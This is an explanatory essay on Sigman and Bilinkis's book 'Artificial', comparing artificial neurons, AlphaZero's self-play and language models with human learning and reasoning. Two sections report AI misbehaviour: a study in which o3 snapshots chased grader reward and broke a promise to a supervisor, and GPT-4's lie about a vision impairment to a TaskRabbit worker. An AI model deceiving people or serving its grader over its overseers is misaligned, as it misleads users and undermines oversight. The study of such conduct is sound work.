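# Mariano Sigman and Santiago Bilinkis on how artificial intelligence works compared with the human brain

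## The book, its authors and the idea of an artificial neuron

*Artificial: La nueva inteligencia y el contorno de lo humano* ("Artificial: The New Intelligence and the Outline of the Human") is a Spanish-language book about artificial intelligence (AI) by two Argentines, the neuroscientist Mariano Sigman and the technologist Santiago Bilinkis. Debate, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published it in 2023, within a year of the release of the chatbot ChatGPT. Sigman and Bilinkis explain how current AI works to readers with no technical training, and repeatedly compare it with the human mind.

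The book has a short prologue, eleven chapters, an epilogue and a glossary. It opens with the history of the field, then covers chatbots and how to question them, and later education, work, psychology and war. *Artificial. La nueva Inteligencia y el contorno de la humano*, a review by Miranda Baires (2025) in a Salvadoran journal, praised the book's clear writing and recommended it as an introduction to the subject. Sigman and Bilinkis state in the book that they did not use ChatGPT, and Martínez Ron (2023) raised this when he interviewed Sigman for the Spanish news site elDiario.es.

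Penguin Random House presents the book as the reflections of two authors who urge caution without pessimism. The publisher also says that it is not a book of prophecies, which is only partly right, because Sigman and Bilinkis make one major forecast, that people will lose their place as the most intelligent species on the planet.

### The authors

According to MUNTREF Art and Science Center's *Mariano Sigman*, a page from a university museum in Buenos Aires, Sigman took a physics degree at the University of Buenos Aires and a doctorate in neuroscience at Rockefeller University in New York, then held a postdoctoral post in cognitive science at the Collège de France in Paris. Neurotree's *Mariano Sigman*, an entry in a database of who trained whom, dates the doctorate to 1997–2002 and lists the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene as his postdoctoral supervisor. Sigman later founded two laboratories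 in Buenos Aires, and much of his research is about how people make decisions and how confident they feel about them.

IMBES's *Mariano Sigman*, a page from a society for research on mind, brain and education, calls him a director of the Human Brain Project, a large European effort to model the brain with computers. The museum says he directed the project's programme on decision making, a narrower claim that is more likely to be right.

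Sigman had already compared brains and computers in his own research. In the James S. McDonnell Foundation's *From single decisions to mental programs*, the summary of a six-year grant of $600,000, he asks why people understand a joke without effort but struggle with 1279 × 563, which even the most primitive calculator solves at once. He hypothesizes that the brain is a hybrid. Most of it makes fast guesses by weighing many possibilities in parallel and drawing on what it has learned. Conscious reasoning sits on top of this and works slowly, one step at a time. Only this slow part resembles the computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing imagined, which handles symbols in sequence. The hypothesis comes from Sigman's research and not from the book, but it helps explain why a neuroscientist might find neural networks more familiar than ordinary programs.

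Bilinkis trained as an economist. He graduated with a gold medal from the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina and in 1997 co-founded Officenet, an office-supplies company that the American chain Staples later bought (Hadad, 2026, *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros*). By the time of a talk in Montevideo in November 2022, he had published two earlier books (Universidad ORT Uruguay, 2022, *Santiago Bilinkis*). On his website, he describes himself as a communicator, writer and entrepreneur.

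Bilinkis was a student at Singularity University, a private institution in Silicon Valley, though some writing about the book calls him a scientist there. According to Alacero's conference speaker page, *Santiago Bilinkis*, he won a place in 2010 on the programme, which ran on a NASA campus. Lifeboat Foundation's *Santiago Bilinkis* lists him among that year's graduates. Neither author is known for building AI systems, so the book's expertise is deepest on the human side of the comparison.

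### The book's history of AI

As Miranda Baires summarises it, the book's history begins with Turing and the effort to break Nazi codes in the Second World War. The review refers to Turing and "his Enigma machine", but the Enigma codes were German and Turing broke them, as Lahoz-Beltra explains in *Turing La computacion* (2024). A course guide from the Carlos III University of Madrid (UC3M) traces the idea of machines that learn through training to Turing's 1948 paper *Intelligent Machinery*. The book's next landmark is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum programmed in 1966 to play the part of a psychotherapist. During the Cold War, a few physicists, mathematicians and neurophysiologists worked on neural networks at the margins of academic life. These networks became central after graphics processors, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, made them fast and the internet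 supplied the data. Then came programs such as AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, and later ChatGPT.

### What an artificial neuron computes

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers, and it learns by changing those numbers. The name goes back to a comparison that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts drew in 1943, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* recounts. To describe the nervous system, they treated each brain cell, or neuron, as a logic device that either turns on or does not. Such a unit computes "and" if it turns on only when both of its inputs are on, and "or" if it turns on when at least one of them is. Networks of these units can carry out simple calculations on true and false statements.

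In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt publicised a machine, the perceptron, that could also learn. It read a row of holes in a punched card and predicted whether the next hole would fall on the left or the right. Each connection had a weight, a number that set how strongly one unit influenced another, and the machine adjusted its weights depending on whether its predictions were right.

The units in today's networks still work in much the same way. Each one multiplies every input by its weight, adds up the results, and adds one more adjustable number, the bias, which makes the unit easier or harder to activate. It then passes the total through a simple function, often one that leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

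Take a unit with two inputs, 1 and 0.5. These might be the brightness of two points in a picture, or the outputs of two other units. The weights are 0.8 and −0.4, and the bias is −0.1. The total is

(0.8 × 1) + (−0.4 × 0.5) − 0.1 = 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5

Since 0.5 is positive, the function outputs it unchanged. With inputs of 0 and 1, the total would be −0.5 and the output would be 0.

Without the simple function at the end, a single layer of units could compute anything that a hundred layers could, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

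### One step of training

Training is the repeated adjustment of weights so that the output comes closer to what is wanted. Suppose that for these two inputs the output ought to be 1. The first thing to fix is a measure of how wrong 0.5 is. A usual one is half the square of the difference, here ½ × (0.5 − 1)² = 0.125. (The half is there only to make the next formula tidier.)

The next step is to calculate each number's slope, which is how fast the error changes as that number rises. For a weight, elementary calculus gives the slope as the output minus the target, multiplied by the input that the weight acts on. The bias behaves like a weight whose input is always 1. A negative slope means that raising the number would reduce the error. Each number then moves by its slope times the learning rate, here 0.1, in the direction that reduces the error.

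| | Before | Slope of the error | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight (input 1) | 0.8 | −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 | 0.85 |
| Second weight (input 0.5) | −0.4 | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 | −0.375 |
| Bias | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

With the new numbers, the output is 0.85 − 0.1875 − 0.05 = 0.6125, and the error falls from 0.125 to about 0.075. The second weight moved half as far as the first because its input was half as large and so contributed less to the error. Each repetition of the step on the same example removes 22.5% of the remaining gap, and after ten steps in total the output is about 0.96.

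Real training uses enormous numbers of examples, which pull the weights in different directions, so the network ends up with a compromise. Training also has to correct units in the middle layers, which have no set targets. Backpropagation solves this by working back through the layers from the error at the output to find each weight's share in it. An influential 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues showed how to train networks this way, but networks with dozens or hundreds of layers date only to the 2010s, according to Quanta Magazine. The unit above has three adjustable numbers, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, according to the Spanish science news service Agencia SINC.

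Sigman and Bilinkis sum this up in a passage that Miranda Baires quotes: "Once we tell it the what, the AI finds the how." The human contribution, they write, is to define the "función de valor", or value function, which is the quantity the network must maximise. (Engineers would more often call this an objective, and keep "value function" for an estimate of future reward.) In the worked example the "what" is an output of 1, and maximising value means making the error as small as possible, but nobody chose the number 0.85. The phrase is a fair summary, though it slightly overstates what the AI does alone, because people also choose the learning rate, the number of layers and the examples, which all shape the "how".

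### Where the likeness to a living neuron stops

The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that McCulloch and Pitts's scheme is "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems. But a brain cell does, like an artificial neuron, gather signals from many others and pass on one of its own. Brains also learn largely by strengthening and weakening connections, as the psychologist Donald Hebb argued in 1949. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that a cat's visual system passes signals through layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex features, and the networks that recognise objects in photographs use a simplified version of this layout.

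One difference between artificial and living neurons is timing. Living neurons send brief electrical pulses, and the frequency and pattern of the pulses carry information. Cobb gives the example of a maggot neuron, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that fires more the further the animal's body stretches. This is a good objection to the on-off units of 1943 but a weaker one to modern units, whose output can be 0.5 or 0.6125 and can therefore represent a slower or faster rate of firing. A single number still leaves out when each pulse arrives, and it may leave out other information too. Perfil's *Descubren que cada impulso eléctrico de una neurona conserva rastros del pasado* (2026) reports preliminary work at the University of California, San Diego, in which researchers found that small variations in the shape of each pulse hold traces of the cell's earlier activity.

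The units within one layer of an artificial network are usually all of one kind and differ only in their numerical values, whereas the brain's 86 billion neurons differ in shape, length and function. Some excite their neighbours while others inhibit them. There is some evidence that this variety is useful. In 2024 Srikanth Ramaswamy's team at Newcastle University programmed artificial neurons to fire at different rates and found that their networks learned better.

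The brain's chemistry has no obvious counterpart in standard artificial networks. Neurons communicate mostly by releasing molecules called neurotransmitters into the gaps between cells. A slower group of these, the neuromodulators, spreads across whole regions and changes how the brain responds over seconds to minutes. The equivalent in the worked example would be an outside influence that briefly altered the behaviour of thousands of units at once without changing any weights, which standard networks don't have.

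The two systems also change their connections differently. In Hebb's account, a pathway grows stronger with use, which requires only activity at the connection itself. Backpropagation measures an error at the output and carries it back through every layer. Its inventors did not take it from neuroscience. The brain also keeps changing its connections as it works, whereas engineers usually fix a network's weights after training.

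These differences make it misleading to compare brains and artificial networks by counting their parts. Quanta Magazine reports that matching the complexity of one biological neuron takes an artificial network of five to eight layers. The brain has some 100 trillion connections, nearly 600 times the number of weights in GPT-3, but connections and weights are not equivalent, so the ratio is of little use in judging which system is more capable. Energy use is hard to compare too. The brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a large network needs, but nobody has settled whether its "training" should include a lifetime of learning or hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

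Tomé (2026), in *El cerebro en la encrucijada*, suggests that comparing artificial with human intelligence may be a category error, since the two process information so differently. This is close to true for single cells but less convincing for whole networks, which the neuroscientist Jenelle Feather considers much closer to parts of a real brain than any model her field had before. Sigman also compares whole networks with the brain. He told Martínez Ron that the new ones do not really work like programs, because they hold many rules at once, and that in this respect they are very similar to our brain. He gave the example of a hungry person who wants to eat but knows not to take someone else's food. A system could balance competing rules like these without neurotransmitters or pulses, so whether Sigman is right depends on how trained networks behave, not on the biology of the cell.

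## Go and chess: how a program and a person learn by practice

Board games are a good first test of Sigman and Bilinkis's claim that people supply the "what" and the network finds the "how", because the rules already define success. In chess, the value function is the result of the game. Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaZero all had winning as their goal, but people gave them very different amounts of help.

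### From Deep Blue to AlphaGo

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. People supplied the "what" and most of the "how". Programs of this kind score a position with rules that strong players helped to write. A pawn typically counts as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, with adjustments for factors such as the arrangement of the pawns. The program then looks many moves ahead and ignores any line of play it can prove is worse than one it has already found.

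Sigman told Martínez Ron that in the match, the human ability to abstract and to build programs and computers had beaten the human ability to reason with the brain alone. He never saw it as a defeat for humanity, though many people did. His view is convincing for Deep Blue, whose knowledge of chess came largely from people, but less so for later programs that developed their own.

AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, falls somewhere in between. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of human experts, a form of supervised learning (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*), and the program then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, as its lead researcher, David Silver, recalled in VentureBeat (2018). (Miranda Baires misdates the match to 2015.) Move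 37 of the second game overturned centuries of thinking about Go. Lee had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind. "Surely AlphaGo is creative", he said, as quoted in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the later program (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018).

### How AlphaZero practises

AlphaZero learned entirely by self-play, improving by playing against itself without using any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe the training loop in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

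1. The network starts with random weights. For any position, it outputs a probability for each possible move and a single number between −1 and 1, which estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is.
2. Before each move, the program tries out 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has rarely tried, and it keeps an average score for each.
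3. It picks a move at random, with the most-tried moves the likeliest, and plays on in this way for both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the weights. For each position, the estimate moves closer to the actual result, and the move probabilities move closer to the share of tries that each move received.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

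Step 4 reduces this quantity:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result, v is the network's estimate of it, π gives the shares of tries, and p gives the network's own probabilities. The middle term is smallest when p matches π, and the last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large.

Suppose the estimate was 0.2 and the player went on to lose. The first term is then (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, whereas an estimate of −0.5 would have given only 0.25. If the network gave a move a probability of 10%, but the program spent 400 of its 800 tries on it, training pushes the 10% towards 50%. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess because it looks ahead, so training on its results improves the network's guesses, and the next search starts from these better guesses.

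In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. In a 1,000-game match after training, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It had rediscovered common human openings without having been shown them, and it would give up pieces for a long-term advantage that simple point counts miss.

"The AI finds the how" is therefore a good description of AlphaZero. Nobody told the program that a rook is worth more than a knight, although people did choose the learning procedure and the network's design, and DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games.

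### How much practice it needed

The table compares AlphaZero's practice with that of an imaginary enthusiast who plays ten games a day for 60 years, or 219,000 games in all.

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Equivalent human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | about 200 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million | 12 hours | about 110 |
| Go | 140 million | 13 days | about 640 |

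The figure for Go differs between versions of DeepMind's paper. The first version, from 2017, gave 21 million games and 34 hours. When the 2018 version came out with a higher figure, Hiroshi Yamashita asked on a computer Go mailing list whether it was a typo. The main text of the 2018 paper also gives 13 days, which supports the higher figure.

AlphaZero thus learns in little time but needs a very large number of games. It overtook Stockfish in four hours, and if it played at a steady rate, it would have played about 20 million games in that time. No human champion has needed anything like this much practice, although the comparison is a little unfair to the program, since human players also learn from teachers and books, which pass on the experience of many other people.

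### What Sigman found about human practice

Sigman has studied human practice himself, and the results here come from his scientific papers, not from the book. In Sigman and Gilbert (2000), *Learning to find a shape*, people practised picking out a particular shape in an array over several days. They improved dramatically, but what they learned was specific to the shape's position, orientation and configuration. The improvement began at one or two places near the point where they fixed their eyes, then spread outwards until it covered the whole array. Sigman and Gilbert suggested that, with practice, the brain may come to represent the shape at an earlier stage of visual processing.

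People, like machines, can learn narrowly. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one for chess could not play Go. In 2018 Silver and colleagues acknowledged that AI systems with a highly developed skill often failed when a task changed even slightly. Sigman and Gilbert's volunteers had a similar limitation.

Sigman's work on chess allows a more direct comparison. For *Response time distributions in rapid chess* (2010), Sigman, Etchemendy and colleagues collected 2.8 million fast games from a free internet server. One person playing three-minute games would need 27 years of nonstop play to complete that many, and more than 400 years to match AlphaZero's chess training. The analysis covered about 91,000 games between people in which each player had three minutes for the whole game. The researchers measured how long each decision took and used a chess program's scores of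 the positions to measure how good it was.

Players moved quickly in the opening, slowed down in the middle game and sped up again at the end. Stronger players varied their pace more, moving faster than weaker players in the opening, where players rely heavily on memory, and slower in the middle game. On average, weaker players made their first serious mistake before move 17, and stronger players made theirs around move 40. When both players were short of time, a few seconds could matter more than the position. For a player with 20 to 30 seconds left, a lead of about eight seconds over the opponent made up for being a knight or bishop down. *An entropic barriers diffusion theory of decision-making in multiple alternative tasks*, a follow-up study of more than 15 million five-minute games, again found that players were quickest at the start and the end.

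*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, a newer study, found that the longer players spent on a move, the less likely they were to choose the best one. This is probably because players take longer and make more errors in hard positions.

Sigman and colleagues describe two sides to chess expertise, recognising patterns on the board and calculating ahead. AlphaZero does something similar, with a network that evaluates a position without looking ahead and a search that checks the promising moves. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million, and Silver and colleagues call this selective approach "arguably" more humanlike. I agree that it is closer to how people play, but AlphaZero still considers tens of thousands of moves for each decision, while a grandmaster considers only hundreds. In training, AlphaZero also ran the same 800 simulations for every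 move, whereas a strong human player saves time on easy moves to use on hard ones.

### Can machines surpass the people who made them?

In a passage on page 55 that Miranda Baires quotes, Sigman and Bilinkis argue that machines can become more intelligent than the humans who designed and trained them, just as a pupil can surpass a teacher. They say neural networks can pick up on features that people cannot distinguish and learn things that nobody has taught them. Many people believe that machines can never surpass humans because humans made them, which Sigman and Bilinkis call a great fallacy.

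This correctly refutes the claim that a program cannot surpass its makers, because one counterexample is enough. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, which none of its makers could have done. AlphaZero is a stronger case because it became better than any person at chess and Go without a human teacher.

The argument does not establish how far such success extends. Chess and Go suit self-play unusually well because the rules determine the result of every game, both players can see the whole board, and a computer can play millions of games at no risk. A person who runs a school or comforts a friend has none of these advantages, since there is no agreed final score and the situation cannot be repeated a million times. Machines may come to excel at such tasks too, but the evidence would have to come from their performance on those tasks.

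### When the "what" is hard to specify

Outside games, companies often train language models with a grader, an automated process that scores the model's answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a model learns to do what people want or what it believes the grader rewards. The two usually lead to the same behaviour, so good behaviour does not show which one the model has learned. They describe an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin.

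The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two possibilities by giving models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code, while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader likes, the grader's preference determines the choice.

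They applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the conflict was only between users and leadership, their behaviour changed much less over the run.

The most striking results came from a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that the late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those beliefs were reversed. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%. These figures are not for the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and the trend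 was weaker or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests.

Taken literally, the book's formula still holds, since the network did find a way to raise the score that people had given it to maximise. But the score was only a stand-in for what they wanted. In chess the two are the same, because winning is the whole aim. Miranda Baires points out that a value function also carries the biases and interests of whoever defines it. The o3 result is a different problem, which can arise even when the people who define the score want the right thing.

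### Cognitive sedentarism

Students can also raise a score without gaining the ability it is meant to measure. Sigman and Bilinkis worry that people who leave mental work to machines will lose the skills involved, much as an inactive body loses strength. They call this "cognitive sedentarism" (*sedentarismo cognitivo*). On page 105 they name four abilities people should keep: concentration, reading, good use of language, and logical and mathematical thinking. According to the review, they suggest using AI in schools to connect a subject with a student's interests and to restore the value of asking good questions.

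Part of their complaint is about schools, not AI. *Sedentarismo intelectual y crisis educativa en tiempos de Inteligencia Artificial* (Pastorino, 2024) quotes their warning that education sold as fun and immediately useful may stop teaching the value of effort, such as spending three hours on a difficult problem. Pastorino, a philosopher in Uruguay, extends the worry to writing emails and navigating one's own city, but he supports this with argument rather than measurements.

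Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025) describe a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Some classes practised mathematics with only their notes and textbooks. Others could also use GPT-4, either through an ordinary chat window or in a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower, and those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same.

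This supports Sigman and Bilinkis's concern about mathematical thinking, but the harm depended on how the chatbot was set up. The students also failed to learn something new, rather than losing a skill they already had.

A newer trial found a similar effect in adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without one. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who let the assistant write the code, though participants chose how to use the assistant.

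## ChatGPT: predicting text compared with human thought and language

AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games, but a conversation does not end in a win or a loss. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes each answer by making these predictions one after another.

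### How a model writes a sentence

Suppose someone types "The capital of Australia is" as a prompt, the instruction or question given to a language model. The program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers.

The lists then pass through a transformer, the network design behind most language models, which combines information from different tokens. In chatbots, each token is combined only with the tokens before it. This calculation is called attention and has four steps.

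1. From each token's list, the network computes three new lists: a query, a key and a content. (Engineers call the content a "value", which has nothing to do with the book's value function.)
2. To find how much "Australia" matters to the last token, "is", the network multiplies the query of "is" by the key of "Australia", number by number, and adds up the products. It does the same for the other tokens.
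3. It converts these totals into shares that add up to 100%.
4. It mixes the tokens' contents in those proportions and adds the mixture to the list for "is".

If "Australia" had a 60% share and "capital" 30%, the list for "is" would now carry information mainly about those two words. Training sets the weights that produce the queries, keys and contents, so nobody has to write a rule for finding the country. The network runs many such calculations in parallel, passes the results through ordinary artificial neurons, and repeats the process over many layers.

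Finally, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but three are enough to show the method. A token's probability is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of e raised to the power of each token's score.

| Next token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |
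| Sydney | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |

The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, a step engineers call sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process. In this example, it names the wrong city a third of the time.

Engineers can make the choice less random by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 4, 2 and 0, and Canberra's probability rises to 87%. Always choosing the token with the highest score would remove the error here, but if Sydney had the highest score, the model would make the error every time.

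In training, the error for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next in the text. If the text continues with "Canberra", the error is about 0.4, and if it continues with "Sydney", about 1.4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error, so a false sentence in the training text pushes the scores towards the falsehood.

A network trained only to predict text continues the text it is given and often fails to answer questions, so companies train it further on human ratings. People compare alternative answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the companies adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. In the book's terms, this replaces one value function, matching the text, with another, pleasing the raters.

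### Where hallucinations come from

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement produced by a language model, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The model would produce this statement by the same steps as the true answer. Models seldom make this particular mistake, because so many texts name Canberra, but they make more errors on facts that few texts mention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

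Nobody can work out a person's birthday from a pattern, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often language models get such facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appeared only once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed.

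The bound holds even if every sentence in the training data is true. It does not make hallucination inevitable, because later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues say the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a model that gives Canberra a 67% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.67 if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only above a stated level of confidence, and basing the penalty for mistakes on that level. If the level is 90%, a mistake loses nine points, and the expected score for guessing Canberra is 0.67 − 9 × 0.33, or about −2.3.

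According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on human ratings can also reward made-up answers that sound confident, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

Tokens also cause errors. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, a word that models may read as D, EEP, SEE and K, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out before answering and correctly found one. Reasoning at length can therefore prevent some hallucinations, but a model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning and has to look it up.

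### The book's verdict on ChatGPT

According to Miranda Baires's summary, Sigman and Bilinkis see language tasks, translation and programming as chatbots' main strengths. They also think chatbots are good at finding links between approaches that seem unrelated. But they warn that chatbots make up information they lack and have no information from after they were trained.

The strengths remain, and programming has improved most. In 2023 ChatGPT typically wrote short pieces of code for a person to run, while the models of late 2026 can write, run and correct programs over long tasks.

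The fixed training date matters less now that chatbots can search the web and add what they find to the prompt, though a model's weights still stop changing when training ends. Searching helps with recent events and rare facts. It does not end hallucination, because the model may still generate an unsupported answer when a search finds nothing useful.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study from November, found that 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still have been wrong very often. Everyday error rates may be lower, because some of the questions deliberately left out information needed to answer them, but the book's warning about invention still holds.

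On page 68, Sigman and Bilinkis say that the quality of the prompt is key to the value of the result, and predict that giving good instructions will soon be a fundamental skill. On page 73, they say that the more information a person provides, the more precise and suitable the answer will be. The advice on page 73 has held up better. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the models' attempted answers were wrong 52.0% of the time when a question did not make clear what it referred to. Special wording matters less now. Users once added "let's think step by step" to get a model to reason, but reasoning models now do so without being asked.

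### Children who learn to deceive

Sigman made three comparisons between AI and people in an October 2023 interview with Martínez Ron, speaking for himself and not jointly with Bilinkis. He made the first when Martínez Ron brought up a well-known deception by GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit during safety tests to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should make up an excuse and replied that it had a vision impairment.

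Sigman said that AI, like children, learns to deceive very well and has to break certain rules before it learns the consequences.

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the testers' own account, describes a less dramatic episode. The testers had given the model a false name and told it to hire a person. A researcher operated the browser on the model's instructions and, when the model got stuck, hinted that the worker could help again, but nobody suggested the excuse about eyesight. The plan failed because the CAPTCHA expired before the worker's answer was submitted.

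Children begin to lie early. In experiments published in 2002, the psychologists Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee left children aged three to seven alone with a toy and asked them not to peek. Most peeked. Of those who did, about half of the three-year-olds confessed, while most of the older children denied it. The children who lied struggled to keep their stories consistent, and adults could identify most of them from what they said next.

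Like the older children, GPT-4 hid something that stood in the way of a goal. But it did not go through the clumsy early stage that Talwar and Lee saw, probably because its training text contained a vast number of human excuses. The second half of Sigman's comparison is weaker. A child who is caught may remember it, whereas GPT-4's weights did not change during the test, so it learned nothing from the lie. Only further training could penalize the lie, and the o3 experiments showed that a model may keep or break a promise depending on what it predicts its grader will reward. Children may also start with more than Sigman's remark implies, since he writes in *La vida secreta de la mente*, an earlier book about the mind, that they form notions of the good and the fair early in life.

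### Rules that exist side by side

In his second comparison, Sigman likened a hungry person's competing rules to those in a neural network. The Australian example shows how a network can combine such influences. Grammar favours the name of a place, geography favours Canberra, and the number of texts about Sydney may favour Sydney. None of these rules is written into the program, but each can raise or lower the scores.

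The hungry person must also decide which rule to follow. In 2010, Sigman, Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues studied a simpler version of this problem in *The Brain's Router*, which simulates a network of spiking neurons. One group of neurons holds the current instruction, such as "respond with the right hand to the red square". These neurons prepare part of a second group, the router, to pass signals about the square to the right hand. A new instruction prepares different router neurons without changing the connections.

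A prompt similarly changes what a language model does without changing any weights, though Sigman did not draw this parallel in the interview. But the router's cells inhibit one another, so when two tasks arrive close together, one response goes first and the other waits. A language model has no such mechanism in its final step. It adds the influences into one set of scores, and sampling can then pick a token that the stronger influence made less likely. Sigman's comparison therefore works well for how networks hold rules, but less well for how reliably the right rule prevails.

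### A conversation partner

Martínez Ron remarked that ChatGPT sometimes produces nonsense. Sigman answered that it is not a "provider of truths" and that people need to know what it can and cannot offer. He recommended using it as Socrates used conversation, to test one's ideas against someone else's. He agreed when the interviewer suggested the word "sparring" for this.

The advice to treat ChatGPT as a partner in an argument, "not a provider of truths", was sound in 2023, because such a partner can be useful even when wrong, provided that the other person checks. The quoted phrase is too sweeping for current models, which answer most common factual questions correctly. It is still hard to tell which answers to check, and the tone of an answer is a poor guide.

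Socrates was also known for questioning the assumptions behind a question, which models do less well. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models sometimes asked for clarification when a question lacked context. When they tried to answer instead, only 27 of 471 attempts began by stating an assumption or pointing out the missing context.

### How much language each needs

Children learn to talk from far less language than a model needs. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is 27 trillion words, or about 270,000 childhoods of language, compared with AlphaZero's 200 lifetimes of chess.

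The ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency. Qwen3's text covered more than a hundred languages as well as mathematics and programming, so much of it taught things that no child learns. Children also learn from more than words, because they see what people are talking about and get replies. Sigman also writes that the brain is ready for language long before a child speaks, which gives the child a head start over a network that begins with random weights. Still, a factor of 270,000 is large enough that a big difference would remain after such corrections, and it is one of the clearest differences between the two kinds of learner.

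### Reasoning one step at a time

People learn efficiently but reason slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in information roughly 100 million times faster. *The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011), a theoretical paper Sigman co-wrote, proposes a mechanism for the slow part of the hybrid brain Sigman describes. At each step, the results of parallel processing feed into groups of neurons that accumulate evidence for different next steps and compete until one wins. The winning step changes what the senses and memory hold, and the cycle begins again. The 2010 paper puts each step at 100 to 500 milliseconds, so a person completes two to ten steps a second.

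That theory is about brains, and the comparison with language models here does not come from the book. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, works in a broadly similar way. It runs many calculations in parallel, selects a token, and adds it to the text, which then serves as a kind of memory for the next step. In the brain, a hard choice can take longer because evidence builds up slowly, but a standard transformer does about the same amount of computation for every token, so it has to write more tokens to do more computation on a problem.

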